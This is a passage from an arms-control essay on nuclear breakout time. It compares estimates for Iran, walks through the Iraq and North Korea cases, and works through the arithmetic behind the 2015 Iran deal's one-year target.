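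*Iran Building Nuclear Weapons*, from Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, disputes that Iran ever stopped its weaponization work. It argues that no evidence has emerged of an end to the work after 2003. That lack of evidence is weak support for the claim that the work continued, and American agencies judged with high confidence that it had stopped.

Iran therefore falls somewhere between the two hypothetical countries, and analysts disagree about where. The Congressional Research Service says IAEA reports indicate that Iran has no viable weapon design or suitable detonation system. It adds that Iran may lack experience with uranium metal. Albright thinks Iran has done most of the work for a crude device and could complete the rest in several months.

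### Why the estimates for Iran differ

Most of the published estimates are secondhand, though Albright's is his own. The Times of Israel's *Iran edging closer to nuclear bomb, Israeli defense officials assess* relayed a report by the Israeli site Walla about an assessment given to Defense Minister Benny Gantz. Sanger and Barnes (2025), in *Iran Is Developing Plans for Faster, Cruder Weapon, U.S. Concludes*, described American intelligence findings, and Lillis and Cohen (2025), in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb*, relied on four people familiar with an American assessment. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compared American and Israeli estimates using leaks and public statements.

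| Date | Whose estimate | Device assumed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 2020 | Former US officials (Arms Control Association) | Not stated | About a year for weaponization |
| June 2020 | Leaked Israeli assessment (The Times of Israel) | An assembled bomb | Two years |
| January 2024 | Albright | A few crude devices, not for missiles | Six months in total |
| February 2025 | US intelligence (Sanger and Barnes) | An older design, unable to fit on a missile | A few months |
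| Before the June 2025 strikes | US intelligence (CSIS) | A deliverable weapon | 1–2 weeks for the material and at least three months for the weapon |
| Before the June 2025 strikes | Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service (CSIS) | A crude device | 15 days |
| June 2025 | US intelligence (Lillis and Cohen) | A weapon Iran could deliver to a target of its choice | Up to three years |

The type of device explains much of the range. A crude device might be too large for a missile, but a country could still explode it underground to show that it had the bomb. Albright's six-month estimate applies only to this kind of device. He says most assessments allow a few years for Iran to rebuild its old program and produce missile warheads every year. Major General Tamir Hayman, as he retired from running Israeli military intelligence, estimated that an "operational bomb" would take about two years,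 according to Binnie in *Israeli military intelligence chief says Iran still two years from nuclear weapon*. His estimate is close to the one in the 2020 leak and far from Mossad's 15 days, so the range can't be explained simply by American caution and Israeli alarm.

CSIS says the American and Israeli figures differ because they assume different devices, with American analysts counting the steps up to a deliverable weapon. But the Congressional Research Service says American estimates end with an implosion device suitable for a test explosion, which need not fit on a missile. If the second description is right, part of the gap must come from different views of how much work Iran had already done.

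Mossad's figure only makes sense if nearly everything except the uranium was ready. Enrichment would take about a week, leaving roughly eight days for the rest. For planning, the IAEA assumes that it takes 7–10 days to make bomb parts from highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and Iran's would still have been gas. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard similarly implied that assembly was the main job left when she said in June 2025 that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months, if they decide to finalize the assembly", as CBS News reported.

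The State Department's 2022 estimate of about a year for weaponization accounted for gaps in Iran's knowledge and assumed the "fastest reasonable path" to overcoming them. So even this longer figure was an estimate of how quickly Iran could weaponize, not how long it would probably take.

The number of bombs a country wants matters less than it once did. In 2020 the Arms Control Association argued that a country wanting several bombs would need much more enrichment and would run a greater risk of detection. In June 2025 the head of US Central Command, General Michael Kurilla, told Congress that Iran could produce enough material for one simple weapon in a week and for ten in three weeks. By that estimate, producing material for several bombs would have added only a couple of weeks, though building several reliable warheads could still have taken much longer.

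Some of the disagreement is only about wording. The Times of Israel reported that in 2020 Iran was six months from producing "all the components" of a bomb, while the Arms Control Association described the same leak as six months to enough fissile material. The first version implies that Iran would also have the non-nuclear parts by then, which makes it hard to explain why assembly would be another 18 months away. The second version fits that delay better because much of the work would still remain.

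### Whether to count weaponization

The wide range of estimates for how long it takes to make a weapon is a good reason to leave weaponization out of the metric. In the first half of 2025, those estimates ran from 15 days to three years, while estimates for producing the enriched uranium ran from less than a week to two weeks. Outsiders can check only the uranium estimates against inspectors' records.

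A material-only figure also sets a minimum time for building a bomb. A country can't finish a bomb before it has the uranium, however much it has prepared in secret, so a one-year breakout time means a bomb is at least a year away if the country has no secret plant or foreign supplier. This is useful to negotiators because they can limit centrifuges but not what engineers already know.

Breakout time is much less informative as a minimum once it falls to a week. A country a week from having the uranium for a bomb might be three months or several years from the bomb itself, and its breakout time would be the same either way. The danger can then look more immediate than it is. In June 2025 President Trump said Iran was "weeks away" from a bomb, but Sherman (2025), a fact-checker at PolitiFact, found that experts' predictions for a launch-ready weapon ranged from months to two years.

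Albright's main objection is that other governments may be unable to use the extra months. In his six-month scenario, Iran begins weaponization in secret and waits until the fourth month to divert its uranium, a step inspectors would probably notice. Other governments would then have less than two months to respond. Governments have missed such an effort before. Iraq began a crash program after invading Kuwait in 1990, and the allies unknowingly ended it by bombing in January 1991.

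Weaponization work can be hidden, but other governments sometimes discover it. CSIS reports that by March 2024 American and Israeli sources had found new computer modeling and experiments in Iran that could shorten the path to a crude bomb. The two governments still disagreed about whether this meant Iran was building one. The time spent on weaponization gives other countries a chance to respond only if they notice the work and understand its purpose.

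Adding an uncertain number of months to breakout time would therefore make the metric worse. It would be better to publish a separate weaponization estimate that specifies the device and how much work the country is assumed to have done already. Many people paid too little attention to enrichment in 2007, after hearing that weaponization had stopped, and many forgot about weaponization in 2025, after hearing that enrichment would take a week. Separate estimates would have made both mistakes less likely.

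## Detecting a breakout and responding in time

A long breakout time is useful only if other governments can stop the country before it has its bomb material. Weiss's test for timely warning treated their response as a single block of time. Separating the decision from the action gives a fuller version:

time to detect + time to confirm and decide + time to act < breakout time

Detection time runs from the start of the breakout until someone notices it. Governments then have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a broken camera, and agree on what to do. The time to act ends only when enrichment stops, so after a vote for sanctions it continues until the sanctions change the country's course or somebody disables the plant.

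If the three steps together take longer than the breakout, the country gets its material first. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* argued that a country effectively has a nuclear weapons capability once it can produce the material faster than inspectors can detect it.

### One inspection schedule, three breakout times

Suppose inspectors visit an enrichment plant every 30 days, and the country begins its breakout just after they leave. The inspectors notice at their next visit, on day 30, and governments take another 30 days to confirm the finding and decide what to do. These numbers are illustrative.

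| Breakout time | Time left at detection | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 335 days | 305 days |
| 3 months | 60 days | 30 days |
| 12 days | None (the material was ready 18 days earlier) | None |

If breakout takes a year, governments have ten months to try negotiation, then sanctions, then force. If it takes three months, they have time for an ultimatum or a military strike, but sanctions would barely have begun to hurt. A shorter breakout time therefore rules out the slower, more peaceful responses first.

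More frequent visits alone would not give governments enough time. Weekly visits would reveal the 12-day breakout by day seven, leaving five days. Even if inspectors lived at the plant and noticed immediately, governments would have only 12 days to make a decision that takes 30. They could respond in time only by deciding beforehand what they would do.

A country that started on a random day would have a 40% chance of a visit during its twelve-day breakout (12 ÷ 30). But a government planning a breakout knows when the inspectors last came and can choose its day.

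The Bipartisan Policy Center put the tipping point at about one month, because the 2015 deal set up a 30-day process for resolving disputes. This is a rule of thumb, since a government willing to use force might not wait for the process to finish, while one relying on sanctions would need much longer than 30 days. The negotiators of the 2015 deal aimed for a breakout time of one year.

### How inspectors would notice

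The most basic check at a declared enrichment plant is a visit by inspectors. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes monthly visits lasting several days, along with inspections inside the centrifuge halls that are meant to have an element of surprise. Since 1995, inspectors have also collected particles from surfaces near the centrifuges. It is hard to keep an enrichment plant from releasing some particles, and laboratories can measure their enrichment very precisely, so secret production of highly enriched uranium is likely to leave evidence. However, the samples have to reach a laboratory first, and that delay matters much more when a breakout takes twelve days than when it takes a year.

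Equipment monitors the plant between inspectors' visits. Seals reveal whether anyone has opened a container or a valve, and cameras record who has moved what. An online enrichment monitor, a detector fixed to a pipe, continuously measures how enriched the gas inside is. This equipment speeds up detection only if someone sees the results promptly. If a camera's recordings stay at the plant until the next visit, they give no earlier warning than the visit itself. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency's plans for a state depend partly on whether the state permits remote data transmission and whether conditions allow random inspections at short notice.

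As of 2005, the agency's own targets for detecting a diversion were one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for such material in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran, who wrote the paper on timely detection, noted that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept actual inspections less frequent than these targets implied. He also thought one month was longer than a well-prepared country would need to turn the material into bomb parts, and too short for diplomatic pressure to work.

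After inspectors notice something, the formal process adds more delay. Agency staff have to write a report for the IAEA's Board of Governors, which can then refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Cochran argued that in the fastest cases there would not be time for these steps. Governments can act on their own intelligence without waiting for the Board, but they may then have trouble persuading others to join them.

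An alarm may also be false. When the agency's advisers looked for ways to put numbers on its safeguards in the 1970s, they included the probability of a false alarm alongside the probability and speed of detection. Governments can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but they may not have time to wait.

A country can end all of this monitoring at once by expelling the inspectors. That would immediately alarm other governments, so it makes little sense for a country that needs a year to break out, but more for one that needs two weeks. Partial obstruction, such as turning away a visit or blaming a dead camera on a technical fault, may be more useful because its meaning is less clear.

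### The twelve-day argument

The Institute for Science and International Security made this argument about Iran in September 2023. Bernard's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* reports the institute's calculation that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in 12 days, using 40 kg of its 60% enriched uranium and three or four cascades of advanced centrifuges. The institute warned that the IAEA might not detect this promptly if Iran delayed inspectors' access. The institute's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023) had made the same point in June.

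Iran could have broken out using only a small part of its enrichment program, and it would not have had to keep inspectors out for long. If it had refused a visit on the first day and then spent a week and a half arguing about when inspectors could return, it could have completed the breakout in that time.

But the warning depends on Iran delaying access, and governments that knew the breakout time was 12 days would have had good reason to treat a refused visit to an enrichment plant as a possible sign of a breakout. However, Iran also obstructed inspectors for other reasons. Albright, Faragasso and Stricker (2024), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, describe how Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors in the fall of 2023, which they call a political act. Iran had also refused since February 2021 to hand over recordings and other data from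 some of the agency's equipment. A government that treated each of these steps as the start of a breakout could have gone to war over a bargaining tactic.

By September 2024 the same authors had cut their estimate from 12 days to about a week. They also noted that Iran kept most of its 20% and 60% uranium at Esfahan, where monitoring may have been weaker than at its enrichment plants. They argued that without constant monitoring, Iran could have moved all of it to the enrichment plant at Fordow before anyone noticed. The breakout would then have been partly under way before there was any unusual centrifuge activity.

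If a twelve-day breakout had gone undetected, there would still have been some chance to respond while Iran built the weapon. But by then a few dozen kilograms of uranium could have been almost anywhere, and bombing a known enrichment plant is much easier than finding a small stock of hidden metal.

### Iraq's crash program, 1990–91

Iraq planned a breakout around an inspection. It held highly enriched uranium in research reactor fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied and the IAEA inspected. Albright (1997), in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, dates the order to divert this fuel to mid-August 1990, about two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraq's own enrichment plants were still far from producing the uranium it needed. Iraq planned to extract the uranium from the fuel, enrich some of it further and have a bomb within six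 months.

Inspectors made a routine check of the fuel in November 1990. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq later admitted that it had planned to divert the material once that visit was over. The diversion would have started at the beginning of the gap between inspections, as in the table above.

Counting the fuel would not have revealed Iraq's preparations until Iraq took the fuel, because engineers could design the weapon and prepare the extraction equipment without moving any fuel rods. If Iraq had taken the fuel just after the November visit and inspectors had returned a month later, they would have found it missing in December, about four months before the target date of April 1991 that the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported.

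Allied bombing that began in mid-January 1991 interrupted the plan by destroying the equipment Iraq needed to extract the uranium, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. Iraq was then ready to begin the extraction but was months behind schedule. Albright thought Iraq probably could not have finished an explosive device before the summer or end of 1991. Iraqi scientists put the earliest possible assembly date at the end of 1992.

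After the war, inspectors quickly found most of the safeguarded fuel. Iraqi staff had moved some of it during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, but they readily showed the inspectors where it was. The IAEA recalled that the first signs "looked good". Inspectors learned of the crash program only after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, defected. Other governments discovered the six-month plan about five years after it began. The allies had stopped it without knowing it existed, so their success is weak evidence of whether safeguards would have caught the diversion in time.

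### North Korea, 2002–06

In North Korea, detection could hardly have been faster. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, the country had frozen its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon. The IAEA watched them around the clock with 15 cameras, and two inspectors lived at the site, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment program. The next month, the international body carrying out the 1994 agreement decided to suspend fuel oil deliveries. On December 12, North Korea wrote to the IAEA that it was ending the freeze.

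Nine days later, North Korea began cutting seals. Most of the dates below come from the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, which puts the first cutting on December 22, but an IAEA statement at the time gave December 21 (IAEA, 2002).

| Date | Event | Days since the first seals |
|---|---|---|
| December 21, 2002 | North Korea cuts seals and obstructs cameras at its reactor | 0 |
| December 27, 2002 | North Korea orders the inspectors to leave | 6 |
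| January 10, 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT | 20 |
| February 12, 2003 | The IAEA's board refers the case to the Security Council | 53 |
| April 9, 2003 | The Security Council expresses "concern" | 109 |
| October 9, 2006 | North Korea reports its first nuclear test | 1,388 |
| October 14, 2006 | The Security Council imposes sanctions | 1,393 |

It was clear what was happening. North Korea also removed the seals from a pond holding about 8,000 irradiated fuel rods, and experts told the Los Angeles Times that it could extract weapons-grade plutonium from them within weeks. Senator Joe Biden warned that North Korea could build four or five more weapons within months. By those estimates, it could have had the plutonium before the Security Council said anything.

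The Council then expressed its concern and promised to keep following developments. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea declared its withdrawal effective the next day, and the treaty's members never agreed on a statement about it. Negotiations continued, and in September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear program in exchange for aid and security guarantees, but it tested a bomb 13 months later. Other governments had nearly four years between the first broken seal and the test, so a longer breakout time would probably not have helped them.

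An earlier confrontation with North Korea had ended better. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium, and in April 1993 the agency's board found it in non-compliance. The agreement that froze Yongbyon followed in October 1994. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions were instrumental in changing North Korea's decisions. But the agreement came almost 19 months after the board's finding, which is longer than a one-year breakout. Diplomacy had time to work partly because North Korea left its spent fuel in the pond while it negotiated.

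### After detection, what?

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had described this problem more than forty years earlier. His RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) argued that the risk of detection won't deter a country unless it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. In a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, he asked, "After detection—what?" He wrote that a violator that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" has little reason to fear even the best inspectors.

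Iklé distinguished measures that only restore the earlier military balance from measures that punish. If the worst that can happen to a cheater is a return to where it would have been without the agreement, it has nothing to lose by cheating. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment deters better, but the countries that impose it have to spend more on defense and risk a sharper arms race, and Iklé doubted that they would keep this up. He thought world opinion would be of little help because people forget so quickly.

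Roberts described another difficulty, which grew as arms control spread beyond the two superpowers. A violation may threaten only a few of a treaty's members, and the rest may not want to take on the burden of enforcing the treaty. He observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and that East Asian members had shown little interest in Iraq's. He wrote this in 2001, two years before the Security Council's mild response to North Korea.

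Iklé's question challenges an assumption behind the detect, decide and act condition, that some government will eventually take effective action. If none is willing to, no breakout time is long enough. Breakout time can therefore measure how much time diplomats have gained, but not whether their governments will use it.

### Would a country use its declared plants at all?

A country that wants a bomb and knows inspectors are watching its declared plants would probably prefer to sneak out at a secret site. On this view, negotiators who concentrate on breakout time are guarding against the method such a country is less likely to choose, and a longer breakout time might even encourage it to build in secret.

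The objection is serious because centrifuge plants are easy to hide. They are small, use little electricity and release almost no material into the air. Iraq's hidden programs embarrassed the IAEA, whose inspections had concentrated on declared sites. In 1993 the agency began a program to strengthen its safeguards, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency's objectives now include detecting undeclared material and activities anywhere in a country that has accepted comprehensive safeguards.

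The best reply to the objection is that limits on declared sites and wider inspections protect against different routes, and each makes the other more effective. Without limits, a country could use its declared plants and finish before anyone responded. If limits were the only safeguard, it could ignore them and build somewhere else. When both are in place, the declared route is slow and watched by inspectors, who also have some chance of finding a secret one. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter countries, though it admits that nobody can really quantify how much.

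Limits on uranium stocks also slow a secret plant. A country with no large enriched stock to divert might have to run its secret plant for months instead of days, and probably hide a supply of uranium gas. Each additional site or shipment gives intelligence agencies another chance to detect the effort.

In 2024, Iran's program lacked both protections. Iran had a large stock of 60% uranium and had not applied the Additional Protocol for more than three and a half years. The IAEA had also lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Albright and colleagues warned that Iran could combine a breakout with a sneak-out by moving declared 60% uranium to a secret site with only three or four cascades. Inspectors might notice that the uranium was missing, but governments would have had only days to find the site. After the strikes of June 2025, governments could see even less of Iran's program.

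## The one-year target of the 2015 Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran and six other governments (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a deal to raise Iran's breakout time to at least a year for the next decade. American officials estimated the breakout time before the deal at two to three months. To design the limits on enrichment, they in effect reversed the usual calculation, starting with the one-year target and looking for numbers of centrifuges and kilograms of uranium that would produce it.

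### The limits

Iran had about 18,500 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,000 of the newer IR-2ms in 2015, according to *Uranium*, the Belfer Center's chapter on enrichment. Only about 9,900 of the IR-1s were enriching uranium, but the breakout estimate of two to three months assumed that Iran would use every installed machine and its stock of low-enriched uranium. In testimony published by Iran Watch, Secretary of State John Kerry gave the same estimate for the start of the talks in 2013. The Belfer Center puts the time at one to two months just before that November's interim deal, when Iran had nearly 200 kg of 20% enriched gas. Iran had none of this gas by 2015.

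A country can have more centrifuges and still meet a target breakout time if it has less enriched uranium. The United States first proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1s, according to a critique of the talks that the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) published in early 2015. With that many machines, each delivering 1 SWU a year, Iran would have needed 10 to 15 months even if it had all the 3.67% uranium it could use (calculated for tails of 1% and 0.3%, respectively). Iran insisted on keeping several thousand centrifuges, so the negotiators had to make its stock of enriched uranium very small.

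| Limit | Duration |
|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Advanced centrifuges only in small tests that accumulate no enriched uranium | 10 years |
| 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
| No uranium enrichment at Fordow | 15 years |

Another 1,044 IR-1s stayed at Fordow without uranium. Iran had to store its other 13,000 or so centrifuges at Natanz, under IAEA monitoring, and dilute or sell nearly 12 tons of enriched uranium.

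To keep its stock of low-enriched gas under 300 kg, Iran would have to keep diluting it, selling it or switching centrifuges off. Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, his Senate testimony on the deal, estimated that the permitted centrifuges would produce about 100 kg a month, a third of the limit. FPRI warned of a "creepout", in which Iran would stop disposing of the surplus and blame an industrial accident. Each extra 100 kg would shorten the breakout time by about three weeks (arithmetic), so one month's surplus would make little difference. After nine months Iran would have 1,200 kg, and Albright thought a stock larger than that could bring the breakout time below six months.

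### How the limits produce twelve months

The permitted stock is much too small for a bomb. The 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, and 3.67% of that is 7.4 kg of uranium-235, compared with the 25 kg in a significant quantity. Iran would have to make the rest of its bomb material from natural uranium.

Assuming 0.3% tails, the SWU formula implies that Iran could turn the whole stock into 7.6 kg of 90% uranium with about 530 SWU of work. Making the other 20.2 kg from natural uranium would take about 3,890 SWU, for a total of 4,420 SWU. At 1 SWU a year each, 5,060 centrifuges would need ten and a half months to do this work. With 0.4% tails, the work falls to 3,940 SWU and the time to just over nine months.

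Neither answer is a year. One way to get there is to assume slightly worse centrifuges. Washington estimated an IR-1's output at 0.9 to 1 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, written only weeks before the deal was final. The low end of that range, with two weeks to set up the plant, is enough (all arithmetic):

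| Assumptions | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 1 SWU per machine, 0.4% tails | 9.3 months |
| 1 SWU per machine, 0.3% tails | 10.5 months |
| 0.9 SWU per machine, 0.3% tails | 11.6 months |
| 0.9 SWU per machine, 0.3% tails, two weeks of set-up | 12.1 months |

This version leaves out two important factors that nearly cancel out. Iran's cascades were inefficient, which added more than half to the ideal time in Albright and Burkhard's pre-deal estimate. Increasing the work by half, with 1 SWU per machine and two weeks of set-up, raises the breakout time to about 16 months. But Iran could also take IR-1s out of storage during the breakout. If it reinstalled two cascades a month, or about 340 machines, the time would fall back to 11.9 months (arithmetic).

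In 2020, Albright and Burkhard estimated a breakout time of 12.4 months if Iran reinstalled only IR-1 centrifuges, which is close to the official figure. However, Albright had told the Senate in 2015 that reinstalling IR-1s at two cascades a month would shorten the breakout time to 9 or 10 months. He had given an average of 12 to 14 months for about 6,000 centrifuges with no reinstallation. His institute therefore got about twelve months for the deal's limits in both years, but it assumed reinstallation only in 2020.

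*Coming Up Short*, a later article with a deliberately simple model of the deal, divides the work differently. Iran first spends seven months building its stock of 3.67% uranium up to 1,000 kg, adding two cascades a month. It then needs just under two months to enrich that uranium to 90%. The total is about nine months, which the article brings "closer to a year" by allowing time to reconfigure the cascades, though it acknowledges some hand-waving in this estimate.

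Some critics thought the official assumption about the IR-1's output was too low. In their Washington Institute article, Heinonen and Henderson cited a 2014 statement by Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, that each machine yielded somewhat less than 2 SWU in practice. They presumed that he was measuring the weight of the gas, in which case the output would be about 1.3 SWU by the usual measure and the breakout time seven or eight months. According to the same article, Iran's own figure was 0.66 SWU per machine, which would give a breakout time of almost 16 months (calculated here with 0.3% tails and no set-up time). Brookings defended 1 SWU, arguing that it matched eight years of operating history and that Iran had little reason to run its machines slowly because it had wanted to build up a large stock quickly.

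Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, also argued in the *New York Times* that Iran might need less than 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb. The Wisconsin Project's assumption of 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium would cut the ideal ten and a half months to about seven (arithmetic). Brookings called Kuperman's point about the amount of uranium his "most salient argument", but replied that a country risking so much on its first bomb would want a design it could be sure of.

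Twelve months was therefore a reasonable central estimate for the machines Iran could run under the deal, not the "minimum of a year" that Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz promised in a statement on the negotiations.

### The IR-2m centrifuges in storage

The most serious technical dispute was about the 1,008 IR-2m centrifuges that Iran had to put in storage. They could do about 4 SWU a year each, or about 4,000 in total, nearly 80% as much as all 5,060 permitted IR-1s. According to Albright and Burkhard, the US Energy Department reached its twelve-month estimate by assuming that Iran would leave the IR-2ms in storage. Albright's institute assumed Iran would reinstall them first, and estimated a breakout time of six to seven months in the 2015 testimony and seven to eight months in 2020.

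The evidence for the department's assumption is secondhand. Albright and Burkhard say that senior department officials, and later French officials, told one of them about it several times in private. They add that the deal's supporters did not welcome a more nuanced public discussion. Their account is hard to check independently, but it is consistent with the institute's own model, which gives about twelve months only when it leaves out the IR-2ms.

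The two sides disagreed much less about how fast Iran could install centrifuges. Moniz told the Senate that reinstalling everything would take two to three years, which Albright converted to an average of two to just over three cascades a month. Albright and another government in the negotiations both assumed no more than two a month. Iran had worked slightly faster in the past. Brookings reports that Iran installed a little over 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the following year. That works out to between two and a half and three cascades a month.

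The main question was which machines Iran would choose. Albright argued that a country in a hurry would start with its best ones. Iran had run a cascade of IR-2ms at its pilot plant for several years, and the deal seemed to leave some of the equipment for feeding and withdrawing gas in place at Natanz, which would give Iran a head start. But Iran had never operated any of its six IR-2m cascades in the main plant, so it would risk discovering during a breakout that they didn't work. Albright acknowledged that risk but thought the time saved would make it worth taking. He called his assessment preliminary and said the discrepancy with the official estimate needed clarification.

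Kuperman found it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would break out with only 5,060 centrifuges while thousands more sat in storage, and he wanted Iran's old IR-1s destroyed. Brookings agreed that Iran would use the stored machines, but pointed out that installing and balancing them takes a long time, and that centrifuges tend to break when technicians rush the job. It also thought destroying the old machines would backfire, because Iran would then demand factories to replace centrifuges that wore out, and legitimate production would make secret production harder to spot.

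This is a good argument for storing IR-1s, which Iran needed as spares. It is much weaker for the IR-2ms, because Iran could not use them to produce enriched uranium for ten years and so needed no spares. Albright recommended dismantling the IR-2ms in a way that would make them difficult or impossible to reuse. FPRI had already questioned whether disabling machines without destroying them would work, noting that North Korea had undone many similar measures faster than expected.

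Later evidence mostly supports Albright. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019, after the United States had withdrawn, and early on it reinstalled a cascade of IR-2ms. That shows the machines were usable and that Iran wanted them. But Iran reinstalled only one cascade, at the pilot plant, where it already had experience, so this doesn't show that it could have installed six in the main plant within three months.

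By 2025 Iran was installing nearly six cascades a month, according to *Coming Up Short*, which cites IAEA reports. The article cautions that Iran may have been using stockpiled centrifuges rather than making new ones. That would make the evidence more relevant to the 2015 dispute, because a breakout under the deal would also have used machines from storage. But Iran had ten more years of practice by 2025.

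The table shows how much these choices matter. Its figures are calculated from the same assumptions as the 11.9-month estimate above, with IR-2ms delivering 4 SWU a year.

| What Iran reinstalls | Two cascades a month | Six cascades a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.2 months | 16.2 months |
| IR-1s only | 11.9 months | 9.0 months |
| IR-2ms first, then IR-1s | 9.3 months | 7.5 months |

Albright's times for the IR-2m case are shorter than the 9.3 months here, partly because he counts 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in total rather than 27.8 kg. Albright and Burkhard also assume that IR-2ms break less often and work better than IR-1s.

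A government planning for the worst should have used a figure closer to eight months than twelve. Eight months was still about three times what Iran would have needed before the deal, and Albright and Burkhard call it substantial. The four-month difference mattered more for the time left to respond. Heinonen and Henderson thought establishing almost any violation would take several months, because technical agencies would have to reach a judgment, and political leaders would have to accept it and then persuade other countries. If that took four months, governments would have eight months left to act with a twelve-month breakout time, but only four with an eight-month one.

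### Why a year, and what Congress heard

According to the Washington Institute article, American officials thought a full year would be enough time to detect a violation and take diplomatic or military action. This was a judgment, as no calculation shows that one year is the right breakout time. Given how slowly governments had responded to North Korea, a few months would have been too short for much diplomacy, and even a year did not leave much time to spare.

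The one-year target also had a political use. FPRI quoted Gary Samore, who coordinated arms control policy in the White House during Barack Obama's first term, as saying that the administration needed a one-year breakout time "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". An increase in breakout time from two months to twelve was much easier to explain than a list of centrifuge types.

Kerry and Moniz used breakout time to defend the deal before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on July 23, 2015. Moniz wrote in his prepared testimony that the limits would extend breakout time to at least a year for at least ten years, giving "sufficient lead time to respond" if Iran's program turned out not to be peaceful. Kerry mainly argued that if Congress rejected the deal, Iran's breakout time would immediately return to two or three months and the international support behind the agreement would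 disappear. He dismissed the idea of Iran's complete capitulation as a fantasy.

Some senators were more concerned about what the deal allowed Iran to keep. Bob Corker, the committee's Republican chairman, opened the hearing by accusing the administration of enabling "a state sponsor of terror" to obtain an industrial nuclear program, according to WOSU Public Media's *Kerry, Moniz Face Off With Skeptical Lawmakers Over Iran Deal* (2015). He saw only one practical need for such a program. The Iran Primer's *Kerry, Moniz Testify on Iran Deal* (2015) records that Ben Cardin, the senior Democrat, wanted to know the breakout times and what would happen when the limits ended.

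FPRI objected more fundamentally that extra time was less useful than the administration claimed. The United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb Iran's enrichment plants, so the rest of the year would matter only if diplomacy could work during a breakout. FPRI doubted that it could, because a government already rushing to build a bomb would be unlikely to change its mind. It also suggested that a short breakout time might deter Iran better, because Iran would expect an immediate attack instead of months of bargaining.

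A short breakout time deters Iran only if it believes that other governments will notice a breakout at once and be willing to go to war on early evidence. If those governments aren't sure whether a breakout is under way, a short time helps Iran. With a longer breakout time, they could still use force early. FPRI has a stronger case for doubting that negotiations would succeed midway through a breakout, though the threat of sanctions or an ultimatum might still persuade a government to stop before it finished.

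Both sides pointed out that one bomb would do Iran little good. FPRI concluded that the one-bomb estimate measured something Iran was unlikely to attempt. Kerry and the Arms Control Association used the point to defend the deal, since making material for several bombs would take longer. If they are right, the one-year figure understated the protection the deal gave at Iran's declared plants. FPRI's criticism still applies to the administration's starting figure of two to three months, which made the deal look urgent but was also the time needed to make material for only one bomb.

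The Arms Control Association described the aim as making breakout "a more difficult and unattractive policy option", not an impossible one. The deal also gave inspectors access to suspect sites within 24 days of a formal request. Albright says this was a compromise between Iran's demand for three months and other governments' preference for a few days at most. He thought Iran could probably clear out a small centrifuge plant in that time, but would have trouble hiding one with thousands of machines.

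### The decline after year ten

The limit on operating centrifuges lasted ten years and the limits on uranium lasted fifteen, so the breakout time was going to fall in stages. How far it would fall depended on an enrichment plan that Iran submitted to the IAEA and the parties kept confidential. The Associated Press obtained the plan in 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) then reproduced the plan's text and estimated its effect on the breakout time.

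During years 11 to 13, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s, another advanced model. The number depended on how well the machines performed, so that total capacity would come to about 12,500 SWU a year. Iran would also add one full cascade each of two newer models, the IR-6 and IR-8. The institute calculated the total at the end of year 13:

12,500 + 975 + 1,092 = 14,567 SWU a year

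This is about three times the capacity Iran had under the ten-year limit, so the institute divided twelve months by three and got a breakout time of four months. It had previously estimated six months, based on conversations with American and European officials. The institute warned that this scaling may underestimate the time, and the IR-8 figure was theoretical because that model had never enriched uranium. Still, the plan contradicts the Arms Control Association's guide, which says the limits in years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's overall enrichment capacity the same.

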